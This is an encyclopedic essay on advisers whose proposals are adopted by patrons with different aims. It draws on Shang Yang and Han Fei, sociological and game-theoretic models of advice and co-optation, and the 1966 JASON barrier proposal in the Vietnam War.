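# Advisers whose proposals are adopted by powerful patrons with different aims

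## What it means to adopt advice without its aim

Rulers, ministries and companies often act on proposals from advisers who cannot compel them to. The adviser has a purpose and usually sets limits on how the proposal should be carried out. The patron can adopt the idea, ignore the limits and use it for a different purpose. Historians have described this in royal courts, sociologists have studied it in public agencies, and economists have built formal models of advice between parties who want different things. The best-documented cases, including the atomic bomb and the American war in Vietnam, date from the twentieth century. This is now a practical problem for people who propose safety measures to AI companies and governments.

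### Shang Yang and Han Fei

An early example comes from China's Warring States period (453–221 BCE), when rival kingdoms fought with ever larger armies. Gongsun Yang, later known as Shang Yang, belonged to the ruling house of a tiny state. After failing to advance in the stronger state next door, he went west to Qin, whose new ruler, Duke Xiao, had invited foreigners to propose ways to strengthen the country. In 359 BCE he won a debate at court against ministers who wanted to keep following ancient models, and the duke made him chief minister.

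According to the historian Yuri Pines's *Shang Yang and The Book of Lord Shang* (2024), Shang Yang's programme assumed that people want riches and standing until they die. The state should therefore let them gain riches only through farming and standing only through war. His main instrument was a system of ranks, eventually twenty, open to most men whatever their birth. A soldier earned the lower ranks by cutting off the heads of enemy soldiers, and a wealthy man could buy them with grain. Each rank brought privileges such as land, slaves to work it and the right to redeem certain punishments. A man could normally pass his rank to one heir, who dropped a step or two, or further at most of the higher ranks. Harsh penalties backed the system. Shang Yang is also credited with reforms of taxation, land allotment, weights and measures and regional government, though Pines thinks it likely that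 some of these began before he arrived and that many matured only after he died.

Soon after Duke Xiao died in 338 BCE, the court accused Shang Yang of plotting rebellion and executed him. Qin kept his reforms and continued to expand until it conquered its last rival in 221 BCE.

Most of what is known about Shang Yang's life comes from Sima Qian, a historian who wrote more than two centuries later. Pines accepts the outline of this account but doubts much of the detail. Excavated Qin and early Han documents show the ranks in operation, and Brooks (2010), in *Lord Shang*, counts three mentions of Shang Yang in the *Bamboo Annals*, a chronicle buried in a king's tomb well before Sima Qian was born. The famous scenes, however, appear to rest on Sima Qian alone. In one, the duke dozes while Shang Yang lectures him on the ways of the ancient sage kings, and pays attention only when Shang Yang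 turns to quick methods of strengthening the state. In another, an innkeeper turns away the fugitive Shang Yang because Shang Yang's own law forbids lodging strangers without papers. Pines considers the quarrel with the duke's heir too obscured by legend to reconstruct.

A century later Han Fei, a prince of the small state of Han, analyzed the adviser's position in "The Difficulties of Persuasion", a chapter of the *Han Feizi*. He argues that knowing a ruler's mind and fitting one's words to it is harder than having the knowledge or boldness to advise him. A ruler who wants a reputation for virtue will despise an adviser who talks of profit, and one who wants profit will find talk of virtue useless. The worst ruler to advise wants profit but professes to want only virtue. He will make a show of welcoming an adviser who talks of virtue but keep him at a distance. If the adviser talks of profit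 instead, the ruler will secretly use his advice and openly discard him.

This last ruler has a professed aim and a real one. An adviser who believes the professed aim will see his proposal go nowhere, while one who guesses the real aim supplies the means for it but loses the standing to say anything about how they are used. Han Fei adds that guessing correctly is dangerous, because a ruler who does one thing to achieve another will not want anyone else to understand both. He recommends that the adviser win the ruler's confidence over a long time and only then speak plainly, but he offers no way to hold the ruler to a purpose.

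Han Fei's own death became the standard illustration of the chapter. Watson retells the story from Sima Qian in *Han Feizi*, cautioning that it may not be reliable history. Han Fei, who stuttered badly, sent letters of remonstrance to the king of Han. The king ignored them, so Han Fei wrote a book. It reached the king of Qin, the future First Emperor, who admired it but still attacked Han. The king of Han then sent Han Fei to Qin as an envoy, hoping to save the state. Li Si, a Qin minister and former fellow student of Han Fei's, warned the king of Qin that a prince of Han would always work for Han. The king handed Han Fei over for investigation. Li Si sent poison to the prison, and Han Fei drank it in 233 BCE, before the king could change his mind.

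The poison and the king's later regret come from Sima Qian. In another old collection, the *Stratagems of the Warring States*, the king executes Han Fei for slandering a Qin envoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* says only that he "allegedly" died in the custody of the king of Qin, the man he wanted to serve. Watson, by contrast, portrays Han Fei as a patriot on a last mission. Li Si may have been jealous, but his warning about a member of an enemy's royal family was reasonable.

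### The parts of a proposal

An adviser is a person or body that proposes a course of action but does not decide on it. A patron is the ruler, state body or company that decides, and usually pays the adviser or controls the adviser's access. Shang Yang was an adviser when he argued before Duke Xiao, but he is not a pure example because he also carried out his proposals once in office.

A proposal has three parts. The means are what the patron is to do, the conditions are the limits on doing it, and the aim is what it is for. In Shang Yang's programme, the means were ranks and penalties. One condition was that rank should come only after merit, so reliably that people would trust the rule as they trust the sun and moon. The aim was a rich state and a strong army, as a first step towards uniting the Chinese world. Qin's rulers shared that aim, and they kept both it and his means after killing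 him. His case shows that a proposal can outlive its author, but it is a poor example of adoption by a patron with different aims.

The parts can also be separated, and four terms cover the main ways a patron uses advice, or an adviser, for its own ends.

In partial adoption, the patron uses the method an adviser proposes but drops some or all of the conditions attached to it. In 1966, for example, the JASON group, scientists who advised the Pentagon, proposed a barrier of electronic sensors as a substitute for bombing North Vietnam. The Pentagon built the sensors but continued the bombing.

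A patron repurposes advice by using the methods it proposes for an aim the adviser did not have. In Watson's reading, this happened to Han Fei, who wrote to preserve the state of Han but whose most receptive reader was the king who was about to destroy it.

Legitimation means that the patron uses the adviser's name or work to justify a decision made on other grounds. A patron can do this even after the adviser has died. According to the preface to a translation of the *Han Feizi*, historical records show the Second Emperor of Qin quoting from it. In Sima Qian's account, ministers asked the emperor to stop work on a palace. He replied with Han Fei's description of the bare dwellings of ancient kings and concluded from it that a man who owns the world may as well enjoy it.

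The sociologist Philip Selznick used "co-optation" to mean that an organisation brings possible opponents into its own structure to avert a threat to itself. For example, a ministry has co-opted its loudest critic if it gives him a seat on an advisory board and he then criticises it less in the newspapers.

These can occur together. Often only a proposal's conditions tie its means to its aim, so a patron who drops them has largely repurposed the proposal, whether or not anyone intended it.

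### Ignored, mistaken and bribed advisers

Much advice fails for reasons unrelated to a patron's different aims. Some patrons ignore it, as the king of Han ignored Han Fei's letters, and nothing that followed in Han made use of Han Fei's ideas. An ignored adviser has cause for regret, but nobody has used his work for another purpose.

Other advice fails because it was wrong. Quillette's *The Ear Whisperers* repeats a story from Machiavelli's *Discourses* about the Turkish sultan Selim, who invaded Syria and Egypt on his adviser's recommendation. Selim won but lost most of his army to disease and famine, and he had the adviser executed. Both men wanted the conquest, but the adviser had misjudged the losses it would bring. The distinction between wrong advice and misused advice matters because an adviser whose plan turns out badly has good reason to claim that the patron misused it. Machiavelli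 concluded from such stories that an adviser should put his case moderately, so that a prince who accepts it does so of his own accord and carries the responsibility.

A bribed adviser is another case, because the purpose he professes was never his. Sima Qian relates that Qin paid Guo Kai, a favourite of the king of Zhao, to slander Zhao's best general. The king believed him, killed the general and soon lost the kingdom, as Qin had intended. Ordinary pay is different. Nearly every adviser takes a salary, and although it gives him reasons to keep quiet, he can still have an aim of his own that the patron discards.

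### Selznick's co-optation and Gamson's table

The idea of co-optation comes from Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created the agency in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region, and its stated doctrine was to work through local institutions, the "grass roots". Selznick defined co-optation as the absorption of new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making structure to avert threats to its stability or existence. He distinguished formal co-optation, in which the organisation shares the public signs of authority and the administrative work without giving up power, from informal co-optation, in which it yields real power, generally quietly, to a group strong enough to hurt it.

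The agency did both. It set up farmers' associations that helped to carry out its programme but decided little. It also ran its agricultural work through the state agricultural colleges, whose allies included the Farm Bureau, the most powerful farm lobby in the country. Selznick found that working with the colleges led the agency to give up much of its policy of keeping public land around the reservoirs and to side with the colleges against other New Deal agencies. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits his account with inspiring scholars to study organisations as sites of struggle between interest groups. His account is also open to dispute. *Power Plays*, a later history that re-examines his work, explains the agency's early years through New Deal conflicts, policy networks and "ruthless domination".

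The distinction between formal and informal co-optation is useful for advisers. The colleges gained influence because they had farmers, money and friends in Congress behind them. An adviser who brings only expertise can expect formal co-optation, with a title and some administrative work. Once inside, the adviser may also start withholding objections to preserve future influence, a habit that the former White House official James Thomson called the effectiveness trap.

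William Gamson, another sociologist, asked how often outsiders win recognition and nothing else. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. For each group, he asked whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice, for instance by consulting it, negotiating with it or formally recognizing it, and whether the people it spoke for gained what it had asked for. Gamson named the four possible outcomes.

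| | Gained new advantages | Gained few or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| **Not accepted** | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Gamson uses "co-optation" more narrowly than Selznick, to mean a result in which a group wins acceptance without gains. Selznick used it for a manoeuvre that may require the organisation to give up a good deal. In "preemption", the authorities grant a protest group's demand but refuse to deal with the group, which leaves it in the position of Han Fei's discarded adviser.

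Protest groups that won acceptance usually won gains too, contrary to what the word "co-optation" suggests. Of the 25 accepted groups, 20 won gains, compared with only 6 of the 28 that were not accepted. This should give advisers limited reassurance, because strong groups may have won both acceptance and gains through their strength, in which case acceptance did not produce the gains. Protest groups could also strike, boycott or riot, while most advisers can only resign.

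The table can classify advisers if acceptance means that the patron keeps consulting them. Shang Yang had a full response for twenty years. After he was killed in 338 BCE, Qin kept his programme, which made the outcome preemption. But the column for gains is harder to fill in, because an adviser can see the means adopted and the aim defeated. Protest groups seldom have this problem. A union that demands an eight-hour day and gets one has achieved both its means and its aim. Han Fei's outcome was preemption if his gain was that a great king practised his methods, but collapse if it was to be the survival of Han, which Qin annexed in 230 BCE. An adviser's result therefore needs separate entries for the means, the conditions and the aim.

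### What counts as evidence

Whether a patron has adopted advice without its aim depends on the answers to three questions: what did the adviser ask for in writing, what did the patron do, and what evidence shows that their aims differed? The same questions apply to every later case, from the atomic bomb to the AI companies.

The first question guards against faulty memory, since advisers whose proposals end badly tend to recall giving stronger warnings than they did. A memorandum from the time can settle what they said in a way that a memoir cannot. For Shang Yang, the evidence is only fair. The *Book of Lord Shang* is a composite work, and one chapter refers to events almost eighty years after his death. But seven chapters use the form of "I" with which a minister addressed his ruler, and Pines thinks these could conceivably derive from memorials that Shang Yang and his successors submitted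 at court.

The second question is whether the advice influenced orders, budgets and laws. The evidence that Han Fei's did is weaker than it first looks. The First Emperor standardised weights and writing, ruled by strict laws and suppressed rival schools, all of which Han Fei had recommended or would have approved. But Watson notes that Qin had followed policies of this type for over a century before its king read Han Fei, so the king may have found in the book a fine statement of what his government already did.

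The third question is the hardest, since a bad outcome does not prove that the patron had a different aim. A patron who shares the adviser's purpose may still drop a condition because it is too burdensome or no longer makes sense, and an elected patron may have promised voters something else. The best evidence is a record from the time of the decision in which the patron gives its own reasons. No such record survives in Han Fei's case, and even his own aim is uncertain. Pines describes the scholarly disagreement in *Submerged by Absolute Power*. Some scholars think Han Fei's goal was to benefit the people, while Paul Goldin holds that his "public interest" is the ruler's self-interest. If Goldin is right, the king of Qin used the book much as Han Fei intended, and his treatment of Han Fei was a separate matter.

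## Why an adviser cannot tie an idea to its purpose

An adviser who suspects that a patron has other aims could refuse to explain his idea until the patron accepts conditions on its use. He could explain the idea but exaggerate the danger of using it without safeguards. Or he could offer a package that the patron must accept or reject whole. Economists and political scientists have modelled strategies much like these three. Their models are about inventors, experts and committees of Congress, but in each case one party knows something and another decides what to do about it.

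### Arrow's disclosure problem

Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a competitive economy will spend too little on research. Part of his argument is that a buyer cannot learn what an idea is worth until he has heard it, and by then, in Arrow's words, he "has in effect acquired it without cost".

The problem would disappear if the seller could keep property rights in the use of the idea, as a patent holder does in part. Arrow doubted that any law could fully protect such rights, because using information productively reveals at least some of it, and employees who change firms take it with them. A buyer who cannot judge a particular idea may rely instead on what ideas of the same kind have been worth in the past.

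Arrow's argument also applies to conditions, though he did not discuss them. Suppose an idea is worth *v* to the patron without conditions, and observing them would reduce that value by *c*. Before he hears the idea, he can only guess at *v*. If he relies on the average value of such ideas, he will promise to observe the conditions only when *c* is below that average, so an adviser with an exceptional idea cannot get stricter conditions than one with an ordinary idea.

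Once the patron has heard it, he gets *v* − *c* if he keeps his promise. If he breaks it he gets *v* − *f*, where *f* is whatever the breach costs him, such as a scandal or the loss of the adviser's future help. He therefore keeps the conditions when

*v* − *c* > *v* − *f*, or simply *f* > *c*.

Once a patron knows an idea, the adviser has no leverage over the patron, however good the idea is.

Conditions are also harder to secure than payment, because a buyer can pay on the day of the sale, while a patron has to observe conditions for years, often out of the adviser's sight. Few advisers can own what they propose. Shang Yang, for example, could not have patented a system of military ranks.

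Arrow's remarks on research contracts suggest a partial solution. Governments that commission military research usually pay the contractor's costs plus a fixed fee, whatever the result. Arrow compared this to hiring a professional, who supplies his best judgment more than any specific result, and observed that past performance affects who gets the next contract. An adviser whose judgment the patron will need again can still withhold it, unlike one who has handed over a single self-contained idea.

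There is some case for letting patrons use an adviser's ideas as they choose. Arrow pointed out that when information costs nothing to pass on, distributing it freely makes the best use of it. An adviser who could enforce any condition he liked would sometimes block beneficial uses. This defence is weaker when using the idea harms third parties, which is a common reason for attaching conditions.

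### What a biased adviser can say

The adviser might instead try to steer the patron by choosing what to tell him. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who hears the sender's message, then takes an action that affects both. Messages do not directly affect either party's payoff and nobody can verify them, a situation economists call cheap talk. In equilibrium, when neither party could do better by changing only his own behaviour, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected mistakes in the original proof and confirmed the theorem.

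To see why the messages are vague, let *t* be the strictness the patron would choose for the safeguards if he knew the facts. It is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and only the adviser knows it. The patron chooses a strictness *a* and loses (*a* − *t*)². The adviser would prefer *t* + *b*, where *b* is his bias, so he loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)².

When *b* = 1/20, the adviser wants slightly more caution than the patron does. If the patron took exact figures at face value, an adviser who knew that *t* was 0.40 would report 0.45. A patron who understood this would subtract 0.05, the adviser would then report 0.50, and so on, so the patron cannot trust exact figures. Vague statements can still be credible because the adviser's only alternative to a true one is a false one that would usually shift the patron's estimate further than a slightly biased adviser wants.

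The size of the intervals follows from the adviser's temptation at their boundaries. A patron who learns only that *t* lies in a certain interval does best to choose its midpoint. At a boundary *t*ᵢ, the adviser must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side, since otherwise he would misreport nearby values. His preferred action, *t*ᵢ + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between those midpoints. Written out and rearranged, this gives

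*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.2 in this example. Four intervals would have a total length of more than 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, but the available length is only 1, so the adviser can send at most three distinct messages. With three messages, the lowest interval has length 2/15, and the cut-offs are 2/15 and 7/15.

| The adviser's message | True value of *t* | The patron's choice |
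|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards will do | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate safeguards | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Strict safeguards | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The adviser is least precise when he calls for strict safeguards. The patron responds with 0.73 whether the truth is 0.50 or 0.95. An adviser known to lean towards caution cannot convey that a hazard is extreme, because he would also want the patron to think a merely serious hazard was extreme. His reassurances, which run against his bias, are more detailed.

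A larger bias allows fewer messages. Two intervals are possible only if 4*b* < 1, so when *b* is 1/4 or more, the adviser can say nothing informative and the patron chooses 0.5 whatever he hears. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that learns nothing by asking job applicants how good they are, since they will all say they are good.

Coarse advice still helps the patron, reducing his average loss from 1/12, or 0.083, with no advice to 0.016 with three messages. But it does not move his choices towards the adviser's aim. They average 0.5, exactly the average of *t*, while the adviser would like them to average 0.55. The adviser's temptation to exaggerate also hurts the adviser himself. His average loss is 0.018, but it would be only 0.0025 if he could commit to telling the exact truth.

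Chung and Harbaugh observed at least the discounting in a laboratory experiment. An expert who would benefit from either of two actions recommended one to a decision-maker, who could also choose neither. When decision-makers knew that the expert favoured one action, they partly discounted a recommendation for it and more often chose neither.

### Offering the whole plan or nothing

A package deal looks more promising. The closest formal treatment is *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (1987), in which Gilligan and Krehbiel started by asking why a majority in the US House of Representatives would limit its own power to amend bills. The House can set its own rules by majority vote, yet from the late nineteenth century it often restricted its members' freedom to amend its committees' bills, and sometimes banned amendments altogether.

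In their model, a committee can spend resources to learn exactly what effects a policy would have. The House sees whether the committee has studied the matter but not what it found. Under an open rule the House can amend the committee's bill however it likes, while under a closed rule it must choose between the bill as written and the status quo.

Under an open rule, the bill is only a message, and Crawford and Sobel's result applies. Gilligan and Krehbiel give the example of an agriculture committee that wants higher farm incomes than the House does. The committee has reason to understate what farmers will earn without subsidies, so the House is sceptical when it requests large ones. Both benefit equally from the information that gets through, but the committee alone pays for the study and cannot use it to tilt policy towards its own wishes. It will often decline to do the study even when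 the combined benefit would be greater than the cost.

A closed rule gives the committee more reason to study the issue. When the status quo would be bad enough, the committee can propose exactly the policy it prefers, and the House will accept because the alternative is worse. The House can also infer the facts exactly from such a bill. In less extreme circumstances, it can infer them only roughly. The disadvantage for the House is that outcomes now centre on what the committee wants.

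Their formulas give these average losses when the bias is 1/20 and the status quo is the policy an uninformed House would choose.

| | House | Committee, before the cost of study |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Study under an open rule | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Study under a closed rule | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The committee will pay up to about 0.067 for information under the open rule and 0.085 under the closed one. The House also gains from the closed rule, despite giving up its power to amend, because better information outweighs the tilt in policy. On the same formulas, the House does best with a closed rule only up to a bias of about 0.16. Between about 0.16 and 0.20, the closed rule is better for the House only if the committee would not otherwise study the matter. Above about 0.20, the open rule is better.

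A closed rule would be close to ideal for an adviser, because the patron could not strike out the safeguards and keep the rest. But the patron has to grant it. The House made its restraint credible by giving procedural powers to the Speaker and the Rules Committee. A king or chief executive who decides alone has nobody comparable to stop him from reopening the package, so most advisers in effect work under an open rule. A closed rule also protects the package only during the vote. Gilligan and Krehbiel mention that administrators may carry out a law in ways the legislature did not want, and a safeguard can disappear at that stage too.

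The historical support for the model is suggestive at best. In the 1970s, several sessions of Congress ended without a national energy law. The House then created a special energy committee with its own staff and fairly moderate members, and restricted amendments to its bill. Energy legislation then passed. Gilligan and Krehbiel call this "more or less consistent" with their model. Because the House changed the staffing, the membership and the amendment rule at the same time, the episode cannot show how much the rule contributed.

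Later work also narrowed the case for closed rules. Krishna (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, found that a closed rule conveys more information than an open one when committee members share the same leaning. When their leanings differ, an open rule can convey all the information, while a closed rule always loses some. A patron who consults advisers with opposed biases may therefore learn what he needs while keeping his freedom to amend, which removes his main reason for accepting a package. In a laboratory test with two committee members, *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) found that even biased members improved the legislature's decisions, though those with more extreme biases conveyed less information.

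Closed rules also face a democratic objection. In the model, policy stays centred on what the majority wants under an open rule, but a closed rule moves it to what the committee wants. An elected patron who insists on amending an expert's package may therefore be doing what he was elected to do.

### When speaking beats silence

An adviser who cannot bind the patron can still keep quiet. The following game, which comes from none of these papers, illustrates this choice with invented payoffs.

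A patron gains 10 from using the means without safeguards and 6 from using them with safeguards. The adviser gains 5 if the patron uses them with safeguards, loses 5 if the patron uses them without, and gets 0 if the patron does not use them. If the adviser speaks, the patron keeps the safeguards with probability *p*. If the adviser stays silent, a rival supplies the means without safeguards with probability *r*.

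On these payoffs alone, *p* would be zero, because the patron saves 4 by dropping the safeguards. If *p* is positive, the adviser thinks the patron might lose more than 4 by dropping them for some other reason, perhaps a law, public anger or the patron's own scruples. This is the condition *f* > *c* again, with *c* equal to 4.

Speaking gives the adviser an expected payoff of

5*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 5.

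Silence gives him −5*r*, since he loses 5 if the rival steps in and nothing otherwise. Speaking is better when 10*p* − 5 > −5*r*, which simplifies to

*p* > (1 − *r*)/2.

With no rival, the adviser should speak only if the patron is more likely than not to keep the safeguards. With *r* = 0.8, the adviser should speak if the chance that the patron will keep them is above one in ten.

The threshold is low enough that the adviser can be right to speak even when the patron will probably drop the safeguards. At *r* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.2, for example, he expects −3 from speaking and −4 from silence.

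The answer also depends heavily on *r*, which the adviser has to estimate and may be tempted to overestimate if he wants to be heard. Suppose *p* is 0.3. Speaking is then right only if *r* is above 0.4. An adviser who believes that *r* is 0.8 when it is really 0.2 will speak, with an expected value of −2, when silence would have had an expected value of −1. Whether a likely rival also excuses the adviser morally is a separate question about the ethics of replaceability.

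If the adviser gains *g* with safeguards and loses *h* without them, he should speak when *p* > *h*(1 − *r*)/(*g* + *h*). If unguarded use of a technique would do nine times as much harm as guarded use would do good, the threshold for *p* is 0.9 with no rival and 0.18 when *r* is 0.8.

Rivals give an adviser more reason to speak, but they also make it harder for him to insist on a package deal. Suppose the adviser could make the patron choose between the guarded version and nothing. The patron would get a certain 6 by accepting, or could expect 10*r* by refusing and waiting for the rival, so he would accept only if *r* were below 0.6.

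### Repeated dealings, publicity and changing aims

The game and the models behind it describe a single decision, but many advisers serve the same patron for years. Suppose that after each proposal there is a probability *d* that the adviser will have another equally good one, and that he never again advises a patron who drops his safeguards. With no rivals, a patron who keeps the safeguards can expect 6/(1 − *d*) in total, while one who drops them gets 10 once, so the patron does no worse by keeping them if *d* is at least 0.4. If there is also a probability *r* each time that a rival will supply the bare means, the condition becomes *d*(1 − *r*) ≥ 0.4, which is impossible to meet once *r* exceeds 0.6. Repetition therefore helps an adviser mainly when he is hard to replace.

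A patron with a reputation for breaking his word may find that other advisers also keep their best ideas to themselves. But they have to hear about the breach first, which is unlikely when the work is secret. Reputation can also make an adviser's warnings more believable than cheap talk would be, if the patron can later check them against what happened.

An adviser who publishes the whole proposal lets voters, journalists and courts see which conditions the patron has dropped, which makes them harder to drop. But publication also makes the method available to every other patron and rival adviser, and nobody can reverse it. Publishing makes most sense when the method is already widely known or when only one patron could use it.

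The most difficult omission is that an adviser may not know the patron's aims. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the patron and the adviser both know exactly how far their wishes differ. Han Fei's most dangerous ruler professes virtue but wants profit, so an adviser who believes him will overestimate *p*. The models also do not let the patron choose whom to listen to, although real patrons do, and sometimes prefer an adviser for his bias. Aims can also change after the decision. A patron may accept the safeguards in good faith but lose interest in them when a war starts or money runs short, and his successor may never have agreed to them.

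## Taking the means and dropping the conditions

The JASON scientists designed their 1966 barrier to stop men and supplies from reaching South Vietnam. They hoped to help end the bombing of the North, but they did not say so in the barrier proposal, and the barrier relied on air strikes in Laos. The documents therefore support only part of the usual story that the scientists offered the barrier as a substitute for bombing the North.

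### The JASON summer study

JASON brought together about 45 academic scientists under the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre with a government contract. They largely chose their own subjects and worked on them about six weeks each summer. Seymour Deitchman, an institute staff member who took part in the 1966 study, described its origins almost forty years later in *An Insider's Account*. He recalled that the seemingly endless bombing of North Vietnam troubled the scientists, and that they hoped to help the United States find a way out. Through George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, they asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara whether he would welcome a study, and he agreed.

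Four of the barrier study's nine main authors, Murray Gell-Mann, Val Fitch, Leon Lederman and Henry Kendall, later won Nobel Prizes in physics. The study relied on briefings from generals, diplomats and intelligence officers, who disagreed even about whether enemy trucks drove with their lights on.

The idea of a barrier was older than the study. According to Brush's *The Story Behind the McNamara Line* (1996), American officers had proposed versions of it since 1961, and the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher suggested another in 1966 to John McNaughton, one of McNamara's assistant secretaries. This left the scientists in a weak position, because an adviser cannot easily attach conditions to an idea the patron already has.

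The scientists' separate study of the bombing concluded that, as of July 1966, it had produced "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to mount and support operations in the South at their current level. McNamara quoted this conclusion in his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that October. The Soviet Union and China provided the supplies that North Vietnam sent south, and their aid more than made up for the bomb damage. The North Vietnamese were also good at improvising transport. The scientists did not expect better results from mining the harbours or flying more missions.

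They did not deny that the bombing hurt Hanoi, and they accepted that it might set some upper limit on the fighting, though they saw no way to determine where that limit lay. Their findings were not new to the government's own analysts. In March the CIA had reported that air attacks almost certainly could not meaningfully reduce the flow of essential men and supplies.

### Mines, microphones and air strikes

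*Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) proposed two connected zones. One, about 100 kilometres long and 20 wide, would run along the southern edge of the demilitarized zone between North and South Vietnam and into Laos, to stop soldiers on foot. The other, about 100 by 40 kilometres, would cover the truck roads of the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos.

In the first zone, aircraft would scatter small mines over the valleys and slopes that soldiers might use as alternative routes. Soldiers could probably clear mines from the main trails, so the scientists relied on detection there. Tiny explosive charges would go off underfoot, and microphones hanging in the treetops would pick up the noise from about 200 feet away. The microphones, which came from naval buoys built to detect submarines, could pick up a truck on the roads from 2,000 feet. Patrol aircraft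 would monitor the microphones day and night and call in strike aircraft, which would drop cluster bombs over the whole area where the target might be.

| Component | Estimated requirement |
|---|---|
| Small mines to close off routes | 20 million a month |
| Noise-making charges | possibly 25 million a month |
| Acoustic sensors | 1,600 a month |
| Cluster bombs | 10,000 a month |
| Strike missions | 500 a month |
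| Patrol aircraft | 68 |

They designed the system to detect nearly everything that moved on the roads and main trails and to destroy about 30% of it. They assumed the North Vietnamese would not keep coming with losses that heavy.

The barrier's estimated operating cost was about $800 million a year, excluding factories and aircraft purchases and losses. Brush gives the direct operating cost of bombing the North in 1966 as $1.2 billion. The barrier would have saved money if it had replaced the bombing, but running both would have raised the total by two-thirds.

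### Was an end to the bombing a condition?

The conditions in the barrier study were mostly technical. Deitchman and colleagues expected the North Vietnamese to find countermeasures within months, so they thought a first version was worth installing only if the government also planned its successors. They wanted a task force to test the components and refine the design before anyone built the system, and a single office to direct all three armed services. They wanted to install the system suddenly and on a large scale, so that the enemy could not learn to defeat it piece by piece.

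They did not ask the government to stop bombing North Vietnam. They wrote that the barrier "would not necessarily replace current efforts" against infiltration and would most likely be added to them. They may have meant only the air operations in Laos, which they had just reviewed, but they did not exclude the bombing of the North. They suggested that if the barrier worked, the United States might press harder for negotiations, increase its military pressure in South Vietnam's highlands, or do both.

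The evidence that they hoped for more comes from outside the proposal. Deitchman remembers that the barrier was meant partly to ease the pressure to bomb supply sources in the North. William Sullivan, the American ambassador to Laos, had met the group during the summer and was more hostile in his *Letter From the Ambassador to Laos (Sullivan) to the Assistant Secretary*. He thought the scientists wanted to give the United States a "plausible excuse" to end the war and leave. He claimed that Gell-Mann had privately called the plan totally impractical but would not oppose it because he had nothing better to suggest. Sullivan disliked the plan and looked down on the scientists, so his account of their motives needs caution. But Deitchman, who sympathised with them, agrees that they were looking for a way out.

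Some officials made the same connection. McNaughton told Sullivan that the government was considering installing the barrier and then suspending the bombing of the North. In a December 1966 telephone call transcribed in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, McNamara told Johnson that some military leaders opposed the barrier because it might weaken the case for bombing.

The generals already had reassurance on this point. McNamara sent the plan to the military for comment on 3 September, days after the scientists finished. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1966) replied that he had not offered it as a substitute for any major military effort in North or South Vietnam, and they agreed with that position. They added that it should not take munitions or aircraft from other operations.

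The scientists and some of their readers therefore hoped the bombing would end, but the proposal did not make this a condition. A written condition might not have survived, but McNamara would have had to strike it out, and Johnson might have noticed. Without one, McNamara could adopt the proposal almost as written and continue the bombing. One study found the bombing ineffective and the other offered an alternative, so together they suggested replacing the bombing, but the patron had to draw that conclusion himself.

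Another JASON study from the same summer fared better. It examined whether tactical nuclear weapons could close the mountain passes into Laos, and concluded that the United States risked being hurt more than its enemies if it started using them. Deitchman heard no more talk of the idea at the Pentagon that autumn and thinks the study had its intended effect, though others later remembered such talk continuing. Advice against doing something is harder to adopt only in part, because it gives the patron no new means to keep.

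### Why McNamara recommended both

In his October memorandum, McNamara recommended building the barrier, at a cost of about $1 billion, and holding the bombing at its current level of 12,000 attack missions a month. He also proposed limiting American troops to 470,000, putting more effort into winning over the countryside, and seeking negotiations.

He had understood the scientists' findings. He told Johnson that flying even 5,000 fewer missions a month against supply lines would probably make no significant difference to the war. But he thought continued bombing would keep up pressure on Hanoi and could be traded away in talks. He also expected limits on the bombing to damage morale among the pilots and their commanders. Still, he wanted the president to consider stopping it at a suitable time, either throughout the North or at least in the northeast.

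The barrier's poor prospects gave McNamara another reason to keep the bombing. Deitchman recalls that he and the others told McNamara it had about a one in twenty chance of success, and that McNamara liked the idea enough to try it anyway. The figure is not in the study, which says only that the barrier's likely effectiveness was difficult to assess, and Deitchman warns that his memory may be inaccurate. If he is right, McNamara could reasonably refuse to give up a doubtful bombing campaign for a barrier that would probably fail. McNamara described the barrier to Johnson as "a little insurance", which suggests that he meant it to supplement the bombing.

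Sullivan also expected that a bombing halt in the North would soon create pressure for one in Laos, where the truck barrier could not work without air strikes. If so, the halt the scientists hoped for would have made their proposal unworkable. He suggested placing the barriers inside North Vietnam instead and suspending the bombing north of them.

McNamara was a patron to the scientists but an adviser to Johnson, who did not keep to McNamara's limits either. According to *The Air War in North Vietnam*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history, the president ordered on 11 November 1966 that the air war be kept stable. Six days later McNamara was arguing for the barrier as an alternative to the bombing, which had not reduced infiltration enough. But in February 1967 Johnson approved mining North Vietnamese waterways and attacking the country's main ironworks, and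 by late April American aircraft had also struck power plants in Haiphong and two airfields.

### Igloo White

Military commanders in Vietnam redesigned the part of the barrier meant to stop soldiers, replacing the air-laid minefield with a cleared strip of barbed wire, watchtowers and manned strongpoints. Marines began work on it under enemy fire in the summer of 1967. McNamara announced the project at a press conference that September, before it was ready, although the scientists had insisted on surprise. In January 1968 the army diverted the barrier's sensors to the besieged base at Khe Sanh, where the Marine commander said casualties would have almost doubled without them. The strip itself was never finished.

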